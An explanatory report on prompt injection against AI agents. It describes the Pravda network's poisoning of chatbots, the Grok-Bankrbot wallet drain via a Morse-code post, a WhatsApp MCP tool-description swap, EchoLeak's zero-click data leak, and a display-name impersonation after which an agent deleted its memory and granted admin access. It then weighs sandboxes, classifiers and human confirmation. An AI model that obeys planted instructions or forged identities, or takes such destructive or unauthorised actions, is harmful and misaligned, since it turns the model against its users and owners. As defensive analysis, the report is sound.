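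Attackers also use false content against AI systems in real use. Check Point Research describes the Pravda network, which published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024 to get pro-Russian stories into AI systems. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. The auditors asked about stories the network was known to promote, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would not have found those articles.

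### Five attacks, two with victims

Two of the five cases below harmed people. In the other three, researchers demonstrated an attack.

**Instagram's support tool (harm, 2026).** Meta's AI-assisted support tool could email a password reset link to people locked out of Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the breach to a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Attackers could therefore ask for a link to someone else's account. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected, and says the breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be smaller, because some of the accounts' owners may have used the tool themselves. Attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, according to Krebs on Security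 (2026).

**Grok's wallet (harm, 2026).** Bankrbot is an agent that moves cryptocurrency when it reads a command on the social network X. It had created a wallet for Grok, the AI system that answers posts there, and treated posts from Grok's account as orders. In May an attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code and tagged Grok, which reportedly translated it in a public reply. Bankrbot read the reply and sent the attacker tokens worth about $155,000 to $200,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar range. Bankrbot's developer said 80% of the money had come back. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the agent.

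In a 2025 demonstration, the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp MCP server and to a malicious one that offered a harmless-looking tool. After the user approved the tool, the malicious server changed the tool's description to include instructions for the agent. The agent then used the WhatsApp server to send the user's chat history to the attacker.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which one email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak files from a company's storage and chat services. The recipient didn't have to open the message, because Copilot read it while summarising the mailbox. Hive Security calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" injection demonstrated in a production AI system.

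In a 2026 demonstration described in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. When the researcher used a channel the agent already shared with the owner, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrator access.

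The answers in the table follow from how each attack worked. Nobody has rerun the incidents with these protections in place.

| Case | Would verified identity have stopped it? | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes, a check on the person asking | Sending links only to the address on file; a second login step |
| Grok's wallet | No, the order came from Grok's genuine account | A list of approved recipients, a spending limit, confirmation by a person |
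| WhatsApp | No, a dishonest publisher can have a valid credential | Freezing tool descriptions at approval; sending only to people the user named |
| EchoLeak | No, Copilot was entitled to read the files | Information-flow control that keeps company data from outsiders |
| Display name | Yes, a check on the account or a signed message | Confirming destructive orders through a separate channel |

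Verifying identity would have helped in the two cases where an attacker pretended to be someone else. The system needed to check the person giving the order, so a credential for the agent would have made no difference.

Grok's wallet is a harder case because Bankrbot treated Grok's identity as authority to make a payment. Bankrbot correctly established who had posted the command, but nobody responsible for Grok had decided to pay anyone. Bankrbot could have required a signed delegation naming the payee and the amount, which Grok would not have produced by translating a puzzle.

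The WhatsApp case also exposes a gap in some designs that limit an agent's actions. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planning model reads them before it writes its program. With either design, someone would need to vet the descriptions and make sure they don't change afterwards.

### Safeguards in products

AI companies train their models to resist prompt injections, but they assume training will sometimes fail, so they also add protections outside the model. In Anthropic's first version of Claude for Chrome, a browser agent released for testing in August 2025, users granted access one site at a time, and the agent asked before making purchases or taking other risky actions. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of site, including financial services, and used classifiers to look for suspicious instructions.

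In December 2025, Google described its plans for an agent in the Chrome browser. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. The browser also limits which sites the agent can read and which it can act on, depending on the task. The agent has to ask the user before making a payment or signing in to a site. For Gemini's other products, Google has described classifiers, reminders to the model to ignore planted instructions, and software that removes suspicious links.

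A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic offers one for its coding agent, Claude Code, which confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses. Planted text may still hijack the agent, but the agent can't send stolen files to an address the sandbox blocks.

The companies have published some results with and without these protections.

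| Product or model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Browser attacks | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Graphical interface, success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The Operator figures come from OpenAI's system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Andrews repeats Anthropic's figures for Chrome, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the companies. In each case, the safeguards stopped many attacks but let a substantial share through.

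Later products did better on some tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser with its newer safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The closest similar comparison for Gemini is the small test by Kurakin and colleagues, which can't isolate the effect of Google's outer defences.

Operators can remove a safeguard without noticing, as Bankrbot's developers did when a new version left out the rule against obeying Grok. The rule had worked while it was in place, and a simple automated test that sent the new version a command from Grok's account would have shown that it was missing. Bankrbot also offered lists of approved recipients and a setting to ignore commands in replies, but these only help account owners who use them.

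### Asking a person first

Nearly every company relies on human confirmation for the riskiest actions. A person may know that the firm never pays deposits, which is information no filter on the page would have. Approval also works against new attacks. In tests of Progent, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. If Grok's payment of 3 billion tokens to a stranger had required confirmation, someone would at least have had a chance to question it.

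But the agent has to ask, and the person has to notice. OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the risky tasks on which it should have. If the person then spots a fraudulent request with probability $d$, the share of attacks that get through is

$$1-0.92\,d.$$

About 17% of harmful actions would go through if an attentive user spots nine in ten of those the agent asks about, and 54% if a tired user spots half. The 92% rate of asking also comes from tests of ordinary tasks, and planted text might cause a model to skip the request. It is safer for ordinary software to trigger the request whenever the agent calls a payment tool, regardless of the model's output.

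There is some evidence that users tire of reviewing permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of them. This doesn't prove that users have stopped reading, because most requests are legitimate and an attentive user would approve them too. But someone who has approved a thousand harmless requests has learned that reading them is a waste of time, and a harmful request looks much like the others.

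A confirmation request can itself mislead the user. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user saw a confirmation window but had to scroll to see the stolen text in the message. An agent misled by a hostile page may also write a misleading summary of what it is about to do, so for a payment, the window should take the payee and amount directly from the tool call. Even then, an office manager may not recognise a correct account number. Showing that the firm has never paid that account before would be more useful.

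People can consider each permission request more carefully when an agent asks less often. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm outside the sandbox. For the printer purchase, the agent would browse without asking and request the manager's permission only once, when it pays.

### What the counts miss

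The searches of the web almost certainly undercount attacks. Khodayari and colleagues call their total a lower bound because their search could miss attacks that were disguised or not written in English. Common Crawl skips websites that require a login, which excludes most social media. The searches also can't cover the private email and documents that office agents read, so they would never have found EchoLeak.

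A hostile site can also hide from people searching for it. In the crawl data she used, Andrews found 136 sites whose headers showed that they had identified the crawler as an AI bot. She didn't report that they sent it different content, but a site that recognises a crawler can show it a harmless page and show the malicious one to shopping agents.

Incident reports have a different bias, toward attacks with visible effects. People noticed the Grok payment because both the command and the transfer were public, and the Instagram attacks because strangers' images appeared on famous accounts. Even so, Meta took 44 days to discover the breach. A manager who pays $299 for a $150 printer because of an attack may never find out.

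The counts can also exaggerate the problem. One host had 2,180 of the injections Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Two-thirds of the archived pages with an injection had contained one a year earlier, so a new count each year would find many of the same pages again.

A firm choosing a defence has poor evidence that it works if all it knows is that no attack is known to have succeeded. Suppose the firm's agents read 1,000 pages a day that resemble the Common Crawl sample, in which one page in 124,000 contained planted text. They would come across such text about once every four months. If they obeyed it 1.6% of the time, as the tested models did with no added defence, they would follow a planted instruction about once in 22 years, so a filter that did nothing could run for a decade without a known failure.

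The calculation no longer applies when an attacker targets the firm. An attacker who can email the firm's agents doesn't have to wait for them to visit a page, and can write a new message after each failure. The firm therefore still has to test its agents against an attacker who keeps trying.
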